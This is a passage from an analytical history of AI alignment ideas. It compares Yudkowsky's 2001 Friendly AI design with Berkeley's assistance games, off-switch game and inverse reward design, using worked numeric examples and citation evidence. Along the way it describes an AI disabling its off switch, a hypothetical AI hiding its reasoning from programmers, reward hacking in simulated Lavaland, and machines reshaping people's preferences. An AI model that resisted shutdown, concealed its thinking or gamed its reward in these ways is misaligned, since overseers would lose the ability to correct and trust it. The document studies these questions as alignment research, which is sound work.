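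In an example with invented numbers, Alice can write either "avoid grass" or "prefer grass". The robot considers three equally likely intentions: avoid grass and don't mind lava, avoid grass and avoid lava, or prefer grass. In the test environment, matching her intention about grass scores 1 and not matching it scores 0, and β is 3. If she intended either of the first two, she writes "avoid grass" with probability e³ / (e³ + 1) ≈ 0.95. If she intended the third, the probability is about 0.05. After reading "avoid grass", the robot gives the first two intentions about 49% each and the third about 2%. It is now almost sure that she wants it to avoid grass, but it has learned nothing about whether she minds lava, because the test environment had no lava.

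Z(w) is very hard to calculate because the robot must solve a new planning problem for every reward function Alice might have written. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues tried two shortcuts. One uses a random sample of reward functions. The other works out the behaviour that Alice's function produces in the test environment, then runs ordinary IRL as though she had demonstrated that behaviour β times. The value of β rises with the robot's trust in her.

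### Planning for the worst case

A robot that maximised expected reward would make little use of this inference, because it would plan using only the average reward. Suppose crossing the lava is worth 10 if the lava is harmless and −20 if it is harmful, while a detour is worth 6 either way. If the robot thinks there is a 10% chance that the lava is harmful, crossing has an expected value of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7. This is more than the detour's 6, so the robot crosses.

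The robot in the test domain, Lavaland, is more cautious. It samples reward functions from the posterior and chooses the path with the best worst-case reward across the sample. If at least one sampled function penalises lava, the worst case is −20 for crossing and 6 for the detour, so the robot takes the detour even if lava is unlikely to be harmful.

This method needs a common reference point for the reward functions. Suppose one function gives path A 1 and path B 4, and another gives A 4 and B 2. The worst case is 1 for A and 2 for B, so the robot takes B. If we add 10 to both scores in the first function, B still scores higher than A in that function, but the worst case becomes 4 for A and 2 for B, so the robot takes A. Soares had described a similar problem of scale in combining utility functions. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared several reference points and got the best results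 by measuring rewards against the average behaviour in the test environment. They warned that the right choice probably depends on the situation.

"Inverse Reward Design" reports experiments on four versions of Lavaland. Alice's training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the maps the robot later faced had 5% lava. The experiments measured how many runs touched lava.

- **Side effects.** The robot can recognise lava, but its written reward function was never tested there.
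- **Reward hacking.** Two sensors agree during training. On the new maps, lava looks like the target to one and like grass to the other.
- **Raw observations.** The robot has no lava detector, only 50 numbers for each square. The written reward function comes from a linear regression on 1,000 examples of dirt, grass and target.
- **Classified terrain.** A classifier that knows only dirt, grass and target labels each square before the robot evaluates it.

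Robots with IRD and worst-case planning entered lava less often than robots that optimized the written reward function literally. Results with raw observations resembled those of the two simpler versions. Every method did much worse with classified terrain, partly because the classifier could mistake lava for the target before any reasoning about rewards began.

These experiments used small simulated worlds, simulated designers, linear reward functions and independent errors, while real designers may make the same mistake repeatedly. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also conceded that a robot that avoids everything unfamiliar will avoid an unexpected pot of gold, and expected that it would do better to ask the designer. In *Active Inverse Reward Design*, Mindermann, Shah and colleagues (2018) had the robot ask the designer to choose between reward functions, picking the questions whose answers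 would be most informative. They reported that this method substantially outperformed plain IRD in new environments.

### Russell's three principles

Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019) gave general readers three principles for designing AI. According to *Summary of Stuart Russell's new book Human Compatible*, they follow from redefining success as machines achieving our objectives rather than their own. Russell restates the principles in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* and makes them precise through assistance games. Each principle also has a model that relies mainly on it.

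1. "The machine's only objective is to maximize the realization of human preferences." This is the shared reward in the assistance game. The robot has no payoff of its own to protect, which is what separates it from an employee in an economist's model.
2. "The machine is initially uncertain about what those preferences are." The off-switch game puts a value on this uncertainty. In the example, it is worth 6 to a robot with 70% confidence and nothing to one that is certain.
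3. "The ultimate source of information about human preferences is human behavior." The assistance game already relies on behaviour, and IRD extends the principle to the act of writing a reward function.

In slides on MIRI's website, Russell worded his three principles differently than in the book. He called them "three simple ideas", referred to human values rather than preferences, and described behaviour as the best source of information about those values, where the book calls it the ultimate source.

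Russell thinks it odd that the field took so long to reach the second principle. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, he recalls that AI researchers accepted in the 1980s that machines would be uncertain about the state of the world and the effects of actions. He cannot explain why most of them did not extend this to objectives, even for problems such as recommending medical treatment, where patients and their families want different things. Researchers on preference elicitation had done so by 2000, but his complaint is fair for most of the field. This history can support either side of the question of influence. The step looks small enough for someone with Russell's training to take alone, but few people with that training took it for decades, so an idea from outside the field may have prompted him.

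He also lists problems the models leave open. The guarantee that an assistance-game robot will not make people worse off depends on assumptions about its prior. When several people want different things, somebody has to decide how the machine should weigh their preferences. Because preferences can change, a machine could also change people's preferences to ones that are easier to satisfy, a danger Soares had raised in 2015.

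### Solving larger games

The games of 2016 were tiny because the number of possible rules for the coordinator grows so quickly. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, avoided searching most of these rules. The human knows θ, so once the planning algorithm has fixed what the robot would do next, it can work out her best reply for each θ and discard her other options. The algorithm also works if her choices are imperfect, as long as they depend on how much each action is worth to her.

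In their test, a human and a robot prepare a meal together and only the human knows the recipe. With three possible recipes, the older exact method took 395 seconds and the new one took 0.11 seconds. With four, the older method ran out of memory. In the solutions, the human also signalled which dish they wanted. If the choice was between a sandwich and tomato soup, a human who wanted soup prepared tomatoes first, and one who wanted a sandwich did nothing for a turn, because picking up bread might have misled the robot. Pairs who signalled this way always made the right dish, while a robot using ordinary IRL with a human who ignored it failed up to half the time. Malik and colleagues tested whether real people behave like this only in a small pilot study, whose results they found encouraging.

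In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), including Russell and Dragan, had an assistant help people build houses in a version of the video game Minecraft without showing it the plan. The house could take about 10⁴⁰⁰ forms, whereas earlier assistance games had fewer than 20 possible goals. The score rose by 1 for each correct block and fell by 1 for each wrong one.

PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, failed at this. Early in training, most blocks the assistant placed were wrong, so it learned to do almost nothing. AssistanceZero separates guessing the goal from acting on the guess. A neural network predicts which block belongs in each place and what the human will do next. The assistant then searches through possible sequences of moves, much as the program AlphaZero does in chess. In tests with a simulated human, the best version of PPO built 7% of the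 house and AssistanceZero built 27%. The human needed 158 building actions with AssistanceZero and 200 alone.

The team also had each participant build the same house alone, with AssistanceZero, with a human expert, and with an assistant that had learned by imitating that expert. On a scale of 1 to 5, participants rated the helpfulness of AssistanceZero at 3.1, the expert at 4.0 and the imitating assistant at 1.7. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They were impressed that it learned from corrections. After someone broke one or two wrong blocks, it removed the others itself.

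Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training chatbots the same way, instead of the usual method of training them on human ratings of single replies. A chatbot that is unsure of a user's goal over a whole conversation would have a reason to ask questions, and would gain less from only seeming helpful. They have not tested this, and they compared their assistant with one trained to imitate, not with one trained on ratings.

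To make the problem manageable, Laidlaw and colleagues trained the assistant against a fixed model of the human, so the human does not adapt her policy to what the assistant is learning. This makes the scaled-up assistant closer to the hidden-goal assistant of Fern and colleagues than to the two-player game of 2016. Laidlaw and colleagues, who include Russell and Dragan, credit both papers with introducing assistance games, and so trace the model to academic work that shows no visible influence from Friendly AI. The credit covers only the mathematics, not the question about the off switch.

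## How far the two formalisms and motives match

The 2001 text had hardly any mathematics to borrow, so knowing who deserves credit for the mathematics of assistance games tells us little about whether the text influenced them. Yudkowsky wrote that he had pulled his figures for programmers' reliability out of a hat, and that using numerical probabilities at all might not be a good idea. He also thought that assigning a single probability of 90% to a whole description of Friendliness was too much like the old-fashioned AI he wanted to get away from. The table therefore compares a design described in prose with a formal model.

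| | External reference semantics (2001) | Assistance game and off-switch game (2016) | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is uncertain | What Friendliness consists of | The human's reward parameter θ, or the value of one action | Close |
| Who knows it | Programmers, better than the AI but imperfectly | The human, exactly | Poor |
| What counts as evidence | Mainly what programmers type | Anything the human does | Partial |
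| Whether the human is a strategic player | She plans around the AI's learning, but has no payoffs | Yes in the assistance game; the off-switch game doesn't need it | Partial |
| How the machine decides | It weighs outcomes by their chance of being Friendly, subject to some rules | It maximises the human's expected reward | Close |
| Why it defers | It may learn something, and its own reasoning may have failed | It may learn something | Partial |
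| Self-modification | Central | Absent | None |

The two formalisms match most closely in giving the machine a fixed aim whose content is uncertain. Friendliness is the 2001 AI's only top-level supergoal, and everything else it pursues, including its own improvement, is a means to that. The Berkeley robot also has one fixed objective, the human's reward, and is uncertain only about what that reward is.

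### What the human knows and does

Yudkowsky wrote that programmers should correct an AI by inferring its current beliefs about Friendliness from what it shows them and comparing those beliefs with their own. They should choose an input that they expect to bring the AI's beliefs closer to theirs. He called both sets of beliefs probabilistic, and the programmers' beliefs merely superior to the AI's.

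In the assistance game, the human observes θ once, at the start. She cannot be wrong about it, because θ is by definition what she wants. Yudkowsky's programmers keep learning, so he wanted the AI to understand that a programmer's later statements, made with more knowledge, should override earlier ones. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' proof that the robot needs to remember only its belief about θ relies on the human having no other private information. If she kept learning about θ during the game, the proof would no longer apply, and the robot might also have to keep track of what she knew.

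The programmers in this account choose inputs for their effect on the AI's beliefs, much as the teacher in the Berkeley grid experiment chose a path. But they give up nothing by teaching, so they never face the tradeoff made by the human who gives up 0.02 on her own turn to gain 4.1 on the robot's. Yudkowsky also did not work out what each side should do if the other adapts to it.

Yudkowsky's AI could learn from more than what programmers typed. He thought it should treat extreme nervousness in a programmer as evidence that something was wrong, and that a brain scan might show it the general rule behind a series of separate instructions. The larger difference is in why behaviour counts as evidence. The 2001 AI uses figures for how often programmers speak up and how often they are right. The Berkeley robot is designed on the assumption that people tend to choose what is good for them, so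 it can learn from someone who is just making coffee.

### A second reason to defer

The 2001 text gives a reason for deference that the off-switch game lacks. Yudkowsky imagined a future AI that concludes it should hide its thoughts from its programmers. The AI may have malfunctioned, or the programmers may be about to make a serious mistake that it is right to prevent. Its reasoning could look the same to the AI in both cases. He thought a malfunction was both more likely and more disastrous, so he wanted the AI, while it still worked properly, to help build safeguards against all such concealment, even when it is justified.

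Suppose, with invented numbers, that the future AI concludes 100 times that hiding is justified, and that 95 of those conclusions come from a malfunction. A safeguard that blocks all 100 attempts prevents 95 disasters and 5 useful interventions. If the AI can lift the safeguard whenever it thinks hiding is justified, the safeguard blocks none of them.

Yudkowsky expected the AI to generalise this to other rules, including "Don't disable the interface that lets programmers make changes to the AI". This is the closest the 2001 text comes to describing an AI that leaves its off switch alone. The Berkeley robot does not doubt its own reasoning in this way. It also cannot rewrite its prior or the rule by which it chooses, while Yudkowsky's AI was to rewrite its own code and so needed goals that it would keep after examining them.

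### The 2001 example as an off-switch game

Yudkowsky's example with 100,000 possible worlds becomes an off-switch game if we add only payoffs and the option to wait. Suppose the action X is worth +1 if it is Friendly and −1 if it is not, and doing nothing is worth 0. The AI can do X at once, or announce it and see how the programmer responds.

| What the AI does | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
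| Does X at once | (90,000 − 10,000) / 100,000 | 0.80 |
| Does X only if the programmer approves | (72,000 − 100) / 100,000 | 0.72 |
| Does X unless the programmer objects | (89,991 − 1,000) / 100,000 = 88,991 / 100,000 | 0.89 |

Proceeding unless the programmer objects is best. It beats acting at once by 0.88991 − 0.80 ≈ 0.09, which is the incentive to defer, Δ, in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' formula. The programmer corresponds to a slightly fallible human. She lets a Friendly action go ahead 99.99% of the time and an unFriendly one 10% of the time, nearly always by saying nothing. A human who never erred would raise the value to 0.90 and the gain to 0.10, so the programmer provides about nine tenths of the possible gain.

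An AI that waited for explicit approval would do worse than one that never consulted anyone, because it would do nothing in the 17,991 worlds where X is Friendly and the programmer keeps quiet. But if an unFriendly X did more than about 20 times as much harm as a Friendly X did good, the AI should no longer treat silence as permission.

If the stakes are equal, the AI has reason to wait until it puts the chance that X is unFriendly below about 1 in 9,000. Below that threshold, an objection is more likely to be one of the programmer's rare mistakes than a genuine warning. The 2001 AI and the robot in the off-switch game reach the same threshold because they do the same calculation. Below it, on these numbers alone, the AI would hear the objection and carry on, while the robot would disable the switch beforehand.

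The translation is easy because the off-switch game is small. The programmer's approval and silence both become "does not press the switch". Her error rate stays the same whatever the stakes, whereas the noisy human in the Berkeley model errs less when more is at stake. The full assistance game would be much harder to translate because it requires a best policy for the human, and the 2001 text gives no way to calculate one.

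### Written goals as evidence

The most striking similarity in wording is between Yudkowsky's 2001 work and the 2017 work on inverse reward design. Yudkowsky wanted supergoals to be "hypotheses about Friendliness rather than a definition of Friendliness". Hadfield-Menell and colleagues wrote that a robot should treat the reward function it is given as "an observation about the intended reward, rather than the definition".

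The two sentences give the written goal different roles in Bayes' rule. Yudkowsky's supergoals are the hypotheses, and what programmers type is the evidence for them. In IRD, the written reward function is itself the evidence, and the robot's hypotheses are about what the designer intended.

Causal validity semantics, the outermost layer of the 2001 design, is a better match. Yudkowsky gave the example of an AI that sets out to type "friendly" and finds a stray "q" in the word. It should normally remove the letter, because the letter came from outside the plan. He applied the same reasoning to programmers' mistakes. If a programmer writes a faulty line of code, or designs a goal system that does not do what she pictured, something has gone wrong between her intention and the AI, and the AI should try to recover the intention. This reasoning covers Alice's robot and its lava as well as typing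 errors.

But causal validity semantics has nothing like IRD's central assumption, that a written reward function is informative only about the environment the designer had in mind. Because of this assumption, the robot infers nothing from Alice's silence about lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues could also have reached the idea from earlier work. They observe that researchers had already treated demonstrations, control signals and answers to comparison questions as evidence about rewards, and they add written reward functions to the list. They also compare their method to models of how listeners interpret speech. Someone who hears that some apples are red usually concludes that not all are, because a speaker who meant "all" would have said so. The similar wording is therefore weak evidence of borrowing.

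### Different reasons for wanting uncertainty

Yudkowsky was designing for an AI that might improve itself far beyond human ability, perhaps very quickly. He described the stakes as "simply, the future of humanity". He therefore ruled out any method that depended on the AI being unintelligent or believing something false. He also assumed that nobody could restrain the AI by force, so a safeguard would work only if the AI agreed to it. Ordinary products were an afterthought for him. After using a data-mining program as an example, he asked in a footnote why such a program would need all this, and suggested that somebody might include it "just in case".

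In their first paper, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues gave a long-term reason for their work, the future relationship between AI and humanity, and a short-term one, getting self-driving cars and personal assistants to make the right trade-offs. They concluded, as practical advice, that designers should expect experienced users to give demonstrations that teach quickly, even if those demonstrations earn less reward. They began their later paper on the off switch with Turing's worry about machines that outthink us, and allowed that "human" and "robot" could, at the extreme, stand for the human race and all AI systems together. Both sides were therefore concerned about long-term risk, but only the assistance-game researchers were also trying to build robots.

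They differ more in whose ignorance they were trying to remedy. The human in the off-switch game has a utility function but cannot write it down correctly, so the problem is conveying it to the robot. Yudkowsky thought the programmers might be wrong about morality itself, and his ideal AI would do the right thing even if all of them were. If somebody later wrote a better book called *Creating Friendlier AI*, based on an entirely different philosophy, the AI would redesign itself to match. He even allowed for an objective morality that no human had yet found. A robot in an assistance game that discovered such a morality would have no reason to act on it unless its human cared about it.

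Both sides hoped that the machine's goals would converge, but in different senses. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues wanted machines that "provably converge to the right purpose as they go along". That purpose is whatever the robot's own human wants, so two owners with different values of θ should end up with robots that behave differently. Yudkowsky wanted different teams of programmers to end up with the same Friendly AI.

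### What the likeness is worth as evidence

Two authors who both know Bayes' rule could agree on much of this by chance. Suppose that each starts from the premise that the goal is a fact people know more about than the machine does. Four other points then follow with little further work:

- What people do is evidence about the goal.
- Doubt about the goal makes no difference to choices that leave later learning unchanged.
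- By the value-of-information theorem, the machine should let well-informed people respond before it acts, if waiting is free.
- This reason disappears when the machine becomes certain.

All five points appear on both sides, but they shouldn't be counted as five separate coincidences. Suppose a historian judges each to be three times as likely under descent as under independent invention. If the points were independent, together they would favour descent by 3⁵, or 243 to 1, but if the last four follow from the premise, the evidence favours it by only 3 to 1. Even that may be too high, because programs for finding out users' preferences had relied on the same premise by 2002.

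The shared idea of a fixed aim with uncertain content is not distinctive enough to add much evidence of influence. The hidden-goal assistant of 2007 already maximised its user's reward without knowing the goal. The Berkeley researchers also gave their own everyday reason for the design, which was that a robot should help a person get coffee without wanting coffee itself.

The application to correction is more distinctive. The question of whether a machine will let people stop it does not follow from the theorem, and the academics who worked on unknown preferences had not asked it. Yudkowsky asked it, and so did Hadfield-Menell and colleagues. Both answered that a machine should treat an attempt to stop it as information about its goal. This is the strongest internal evidence for some connection, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues could still have reached the answer independently. The Berkeley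 paper compares its game with the shutdown problem that Soares and colleagues had published in 2015, and someone who met the question there could have used the theorem to answer it.

The Berkeley models lack nearly everything else that is distinctive about the 2001 design. They have no fallible moral teachers, no AI that rewrites itself and no limit on how far the AI can trust its makers. Skinner's first condition requires the later work to share such features, so by that condition the case for descent from *Creating Friendly AI* itself is poor. However, these absences are only moderate evidence against descent, because anyone who turns a long book into a small model has to leave most of it out. Someone borrowing from the book might well have given the human perfect knowledge of θ to make the mathematics manageable.

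The features that assistance games add are also limited evidence of independent invention. The idea of a human who teaches strategically resembles earlier work by Dragan on robot movements that show an observer what the robot intends. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention that work as analogous to their own method. This suggests where they found the technique, but they could have applied it to a borrowed idea.

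Yudkowsky and the Berkeley researchers presented their arguments for uncertain goals in different orders. Yudkowsky began with an AI that resists correction and introduced uncertain goals as the remedy. The first Berkeley paper begins with two faults in inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) and makes the reward unknown to the robot to fix them. It quotes Wiener on machines we cannot interfere with, but does not discuss whether its robot would resist being switched off. The next paper took up that question as an application of the existing model. Researchers borrowing from Yudkowsky would have had less reason to change the order of his argument, and the change is what we would expect if the uncertainty came from work on IRL and the off switch came from somewhere else. But researchers may not publish ideas in the order they had them, and anyone writing for a machine learning conference had good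 reason to begin with IRL, whatever had first prompted the work.

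## What the Berkeley papers and Russell's books cite

The Berkeley researchers' reference lists may show where they got the question about the off switch and the idea of uncertain goals, if the two came from different places. The table covers the three papers of 2016 and 2017 and the 2018 paper on solving larger games. Its last column lists any cited works by Yudkowsky, Omohundro, Dewey, Bostrom, Soares or Armstrong.

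| Paper | Works cited | Friendly AI writing among them |
|---|---|---|
| Assistance game (2016) | 26 | Bostrom's *Superintelligence* |
| Off-switch game (2016) | 13 | Omohundro on AI drives; *Corrigibility*; Orseau and Armstrong on interrupting agents |
| Inverse reward design (2017) | 24 | None |
| Larger assistance games (2018) | 22 | Bostrom's *Superintelligence* |

The reference lists have 85 entries, counting repeats, and five cite Friendly AI writing. Yudkowsky appears once, for *Corrigibility*, which he wrote with three others. None of the lists includes *Creating Friendly AI*, the essay on coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) or Dewey's paper on value learning.

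### Academic sources for the models

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues cite 26 works in the first paper. Nine are on inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), six on teaching or communicative actions, three on the economics of principals and agents, and three on planning by several decision-makers. The others include Wiener's essay, the work on the hidden-goal assistant, and an investigation of accidents with the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine. They cite the Therac-25 investigation because wrong assumptions about users often expose bugs in software.

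"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" cites a source for each main piece of its mathematics. The coordinator that turns the game into a single-agent problem comes from a 2013 paper by Nayyar and colleagues on decentralized control. The rule that the robot can act on its average estimate of the reward extends Ramachandran and Amir's result, and the robot in the grid experiment runs an inverse reinforcement learning algorithm that Ziebart and colleagues published in 2008.

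Inverse reward design (IRD) has an even more direct academic source, the "reward design problem" that Singh and colleagues defined in 2010. Their designer looks for the best reward function to give an agent of limited ability, and that function may differ from the designer's own measure of success. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead treated the designer as limited and reversed the problem, inferring the intended reward function from the written one. IRL had already reversed ordinary reinforcement learning in much the same way. These precedents make it less likely that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues needed Yudkowsky's sentence about hypotheses and definitions, despite the similar wording.

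The IRD paper takes its terms for two kinds of failure, negative side effects and reward hacking, from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Amodei and colleagues. One of its six authors was Paul Christiano, whose proposal for value learning Bostrom had discussed, so the borrowing weakly links the IRD paper to the Friendly AI line.

### What the off-switch paper says about *Corrigibility*

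The off-switch paper's reference list is quite different. Its only entry on IRL is the group's own paper on assistance games. Several entries come from a public argument about whether advanced AI is dangerous: Turing's radio talk, a recorded debate from 2015, a news article about a Facebook AI expert's views, and Russell's article in *Scientific American*. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues cite the news article for the view that an AI has no reason to resist being switched off unless someone programs it to preserve itself. They cite Omohundro for the opposite view and offer their game as a way to examine the dispute formally.

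"The Off-Switch Game" describes its model as "similar in spirit" to the shutdown problem of Soares and colleagues. According to the paper, the key difference is that its robot "knows that its estimate of utility may be incorrect". An agent with utility indifference, by contrast, takes the programmers' utility function as given.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also describe one case in their model as analogous to the results in *Corrigibility*. If the human's choice did not depend on how good the action was, the robot would be at best indifferent to leaving the switch alone.

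"The Off-Switch Game" gives a selective account of the paper by Soares and colleagues. It does not mention that they had considered uncertainty about the utility function and rejected it. It presents indifference as one way to create corrigible agents, although they had found serious faults in that approach and concluded that the shutdown problem had no known solution. It also uses "corrigible" just for agents that allow people to switch them off, while they required much more.

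The Berkeley group seems to have taken a problem from MIRI with its own solution already in mind. If it had learned of uncertain utility functions from *Corrigibility*, which argues against them, it would probably have answered that argument. The group may instead have found *Corrigibility* only after doing the work and added it as related reading. But *The Off-Switch Game* contains a slip that counts against this, since its related work section calls the paper's own model "the shutdown game".

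Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also cite a paper by Armstrong, who had helped write *Corrigibility*, and Laurent Orseau. The paper is about when people can interrupt a learning agent without distorting what it learns. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call that work complementary because their own question is when the agent would allow the interruption.

### Russell and Norvig's textbook

The textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* shows that Russell or his co-author Norvig knew of Yudkowsky's work well before 2016. Its first edition, in 1995, ended with a section titled "What If We Do Succeed?" In *Human Compatible*, Russell (2019) says the section pointed to possible good and bad outcomes but reached no firm conclusions. Russell had therefore raised the general question in print six years before *Creating Friendly AI*.

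The third edition, dated 2010, covered the subject in much more detail. It reported Omohundro's argument that even a chess program could endanger society. It also summarised a 2008 chapter by Yudkowsky on how to design a Friendly AI. According to the textbook, Yudkowsky wants designers to build in friendliness from the start, while recognising that their designs may be flawed and that the machine will learn and change. Russell and Norvig restated this as a problem in mechanism design, the branch of economics that designs rules for agents with their own interests. The task was to develop AI systems under checks and balances, with utility functions that would remain friendly as the systems changed.

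The summary comes close to the solution by including fallible designers, but it doesn't describe a machine that has a probability distribution over its goals or treats what people say as evidence about them. A machine could be completely certain of a utility function that remains friendly through every change. The passage is good evidence that the problem had reached Berkeley from Yudkowsky by 2010, but weak evidence that the solution had. The book has two authors, so Russell may not have written the passage himself.

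All three papers from 2016 and 2017 cite this edition, twice for its example of a vacuum cleaner with a badly chosen reward and once for its general account of rational agents. So the graduate students on these papers were using a book that describes Yudkowsky's views, though they may not have read those pages. Russell recalls in *Human Compatible* that many people were worried about superhuman AI by the time of the third edition, but they were "mostly outsiders rather than mainstream AI researchers".

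The fourth edition (2020) brought uncertain objectives into the main body of the book. It discusses unknown preferences right after the value of information and covers assistance games under game theory. A teacher would naturally put them there, so the arrangement is poor evidence of where the authors found the idea.

### Russell's notes and Hadfield-Menell's thesis

In the notes to *Human Compatible*, Russell traces the fear of intelligent machines to long before Yudkowsky. The earliest article he knows of on existential risk from AI is Richard Thornton's, from 1847. He also discusses Samuel Butler's 1863 article and the warnings of Turing and Wiener.

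Other notes show some acquaintance with the people around Yudkowsky. Russell thanks Luke Muehlhauser, a former director of MIRI, for tracking down the sources of old forecasts about AI. He refers readers to a 2014 *Slate* article for the more esoteric risks of an all-knowing AI. The article is about a thought experiment that had caused alarm on LessWrong. He also mentions Slate Star Codex, a blog with many readers in the same community. The blog's *Book Review* (2020) lists these mentions on pages 146 and 169–170, at the beginning and end of Russell's chapter on the debate over AI risk and before his chapters on the solution, which start on page 171.

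These references mostly concern AI risk and the arguments about it. They also date from 2019, when Russell had been writing about the subject for five years, so they cannot show what he had read before the first assistance game.

Hadfield-Menell's doctoral thesis, *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), devotes about four pages of its related work chapter to the economics of principals and agents. The section on "Corrigible Systems" takes up less than one page. In the introduction, Hadfield-Menell illustrates badly chosen targets with the work of social scientists, such as Steven Kerr's "the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B". Kerr notes, for example, that universities reward good grades while society hopes for knowledge, and that some students respond by cheating.

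The thesis also weakens the argument for independent invention that relies on the order in which the Berkeley papers introduced their ideas. Hadfield-Menell begins with misaligned incentives, then brings in uncertainty as the remedy, starting with why it makes a machine seek oversight, and only then presents the assistance game. This order is much closer to Yudkowsky's. Since the same author could present the same ideas either way, the order in the papers may have had more to do with their intended readers than with where the ideas came from.

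### Paperclips

In the first paper's main example, a human and a robot make paperclips and staples. A stock example in writing on AI risk is a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips, and which turns everything it can reach, including people, into them. The paper is about giving machines the right objective, so the choice of paperclips was probably deliberate.

The paperclips in the Berkeley example suggest that its authors knew the literature on AI risk. They add little to what the reference list already shows, because the paperclip machine appears in *Superintelligence*, which the paper cites. By 2016 a researcher could also have heard of it from a newspaper or a colleague. The paperclip machine illustrates the problem of a machine that is certain of its goal, while the robot in the Berkeley example doesn't know how much its human cares about paperclips. None of the three papers uses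 the terms that Yudkowsky invented for the solution, such as "supergoal" or "external reference semantics".

### How much a missing citation shows

Reference lists leave out real influences. The off-switch paper's list, for example, omits the value-of-information theorem, the most important piece of mathematics behind the paper.

At least five academic projects before 2014 had modelled an agent that was uncertain about preferences but could learn more about them: Cyert and DeGroot's adaptive utility, Chajewska and colleagues' program for choosing questions, Boutilier's 2002 model of preference elicitation, the handwashing assistant and the hidden-goal assistant. In the first paper, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues cite only the last of these. They also cite a 1999 paper by Boutilier on coordination, but not his 2002 model, which was much closer to their own. Since they didn't cite closely related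 work in their own field, whether or not they knew of it, it is not surprising that they didn't cite *Creating Friendly AI*.

Hibbard, in turn, worked on the same problem as the IRL researchers without citing them. Hibbard (2019), in *"Human Compatible" and "Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors"*, found Russell's three principles very similar to the ideas in a paper he had presented in 2012. His agent would learn a model of each person's values and act to maximise the total. The paper won a prize from the Singularity Institute, but Hibbard thought people had since largely forgotten it. He counted the missing IRL citations as a weakness. He did not suggest that Russell had borrowed from him, and took the agreement as a vindication. Russell's second principle is less similar to his ideas than he implies, because his agent learns a model of people's preferences before it takes any action in the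 world, and does not rely on uncertainty to make it defer.

Conference papers are also short, and academics seldom cite texts that an organisation publishes itself, as the Singularity Institute did with both *Creating Friendly AI* and Yudkowsky's essay on CEV. But this only partly explains the omissions, since the off-switch paper cites a news website and a recorded debate, and the IRD paper cites a company's blog post. Self-publication also can't explain the absence of Dewey, whose paper appeared in conference proceedings.

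The absence of Yudkowsky's early work from the citations is only weak evidence of independent invention. Suppose, using invented numbers, that authors who took the idea from him would leave him out 80% of the time, and that authors who did not would leave him out 98% of the time. The missing citation then favours independence by 0.98 / 0.8, or about 1.2 to 1. If the Berkeley authors' willingness to cite informal sources lowers the 80% to 50%, the ratio is still only about 2 to 1.

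The citations of Bostrom are more informative. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues cite *Superintelligence* once in the first paper, for the long-term importance of giving machines the right objectives, and Malik and colleagues likewise cite it only for the problem. But the book also proposes a solution, in its example of the sealed envelope. In the next paragraph of the first paper, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give their robot a fixed objective of the same kind. They cite no source for this step and describe the flaw it removes as "easily fixed". Citing the book again would have taken only a few more characters, so lack of space cannot explain the omission. Either they did not think they owed the idea to Bostrom, or they thought it too obvious to need a source.

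## What the participants say, and when they were in contact

Hadfield-Menell said of the off-switch paper that "we were inspired by Soares et al's paper on corrigibility". He was speaking in a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan, who hosts the AI safety podcast AXRP and also studied under Russell. The assistance game came before the off-switch paper and already contained the uncertain goal, and Hadfield-Menell names no such source when he describes how it began. Russell is the main witness for that earlier step.

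### Russell on the Paris Metro

The magazine article *AI and Uncertainty* says Russell came to the idea one winter evening in 2014, while on sabbatical in Paris. He was on the Metro to a choir rehearsal, listening to Samuel Barber's *Agnus Dei*, which the choir was practising. He later recalled that it "just sprang into my mind" that the purpose of AI was in some sense the aggregate quality of human experience. A machine with that purpose has to keep learning what people want, so it has to be uncertain about what that is.

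No book or colleague appears in this story, so at face value it supports independent invention. But the words Russell recalls from the train are about what AI is for, not about uncertainty. The article's writer adds the idea of uncertainty, and so did Russell in a video call in the autumn of 2022, more than eight years after the event. He said then that a key part of the insight was that the machine's uncertainty about human objectives is permanent.

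The first assistance game doesn't fit that last detail very well, because its θ never changes and a robot could in principle learn it completely. Russell and his students may have left permanence out to keep the model simple. But in 2022 Russell also had a public exchange with Yudkowsky over whether such a machine's uncertainty runs out, and he may have remembered the old idea in the form he had recently been defending.

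We can also learn little from a sudden insight about what prepared it, as Freud's forgotten sources show. By early 2014, Russell had known about inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) for some sixteen years, and his textbook had included a summary of Yudkowsky's chapter on Friendly AI for about four. IRL is the better documented of the two, because Russell's reasons for taking it up are on record from 1998 and we don't have to rely on his memory. Those reasons had nothing to do with dangerous machines.

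Russell has some stake in the idea being new. In an essay published by the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, he writes "I propose a new model for AI development", meaning one in which the machine is uncertain about the true objective. Calling the model new is fair in comparison with the standard model he criticises, where the machine takes a fixed objective as correct, but less fair to Dewey or to the people who wrote preference-elicitation programs around 2000.

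### What Hadfield-Menell remembers

Hadfield-Menell gave an earlier account of his own path on a podcast, the Future of Life Institute's *Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Inferring Human Preferences with Dylan Hadfield-Menell* (2018). He started out in robotics. Towards the end of his first year as a doctoral student, his adviser came back from a sabbatical and began talking about value alignment and existential risk, meaning the risk that AI could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its future. About a year later he made this his central subject. (He had three advisers and doesn't say which one he means, but the sabbatical points to Russell.)

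The podcast came out on 4 April 2018, when Hadfield-Menell was in his fifth year. His first year therefore ended around the middle of 2014, and he changed subject around the middle of 2015. These dates fit a Metro ride in the first months of 2014 but fit badly with one in December, which would put Russell in Paris months after Hadfield-Menell remembers him returning. The two men gave their accounts separately, so their agreement is some evidence for the earlier date.

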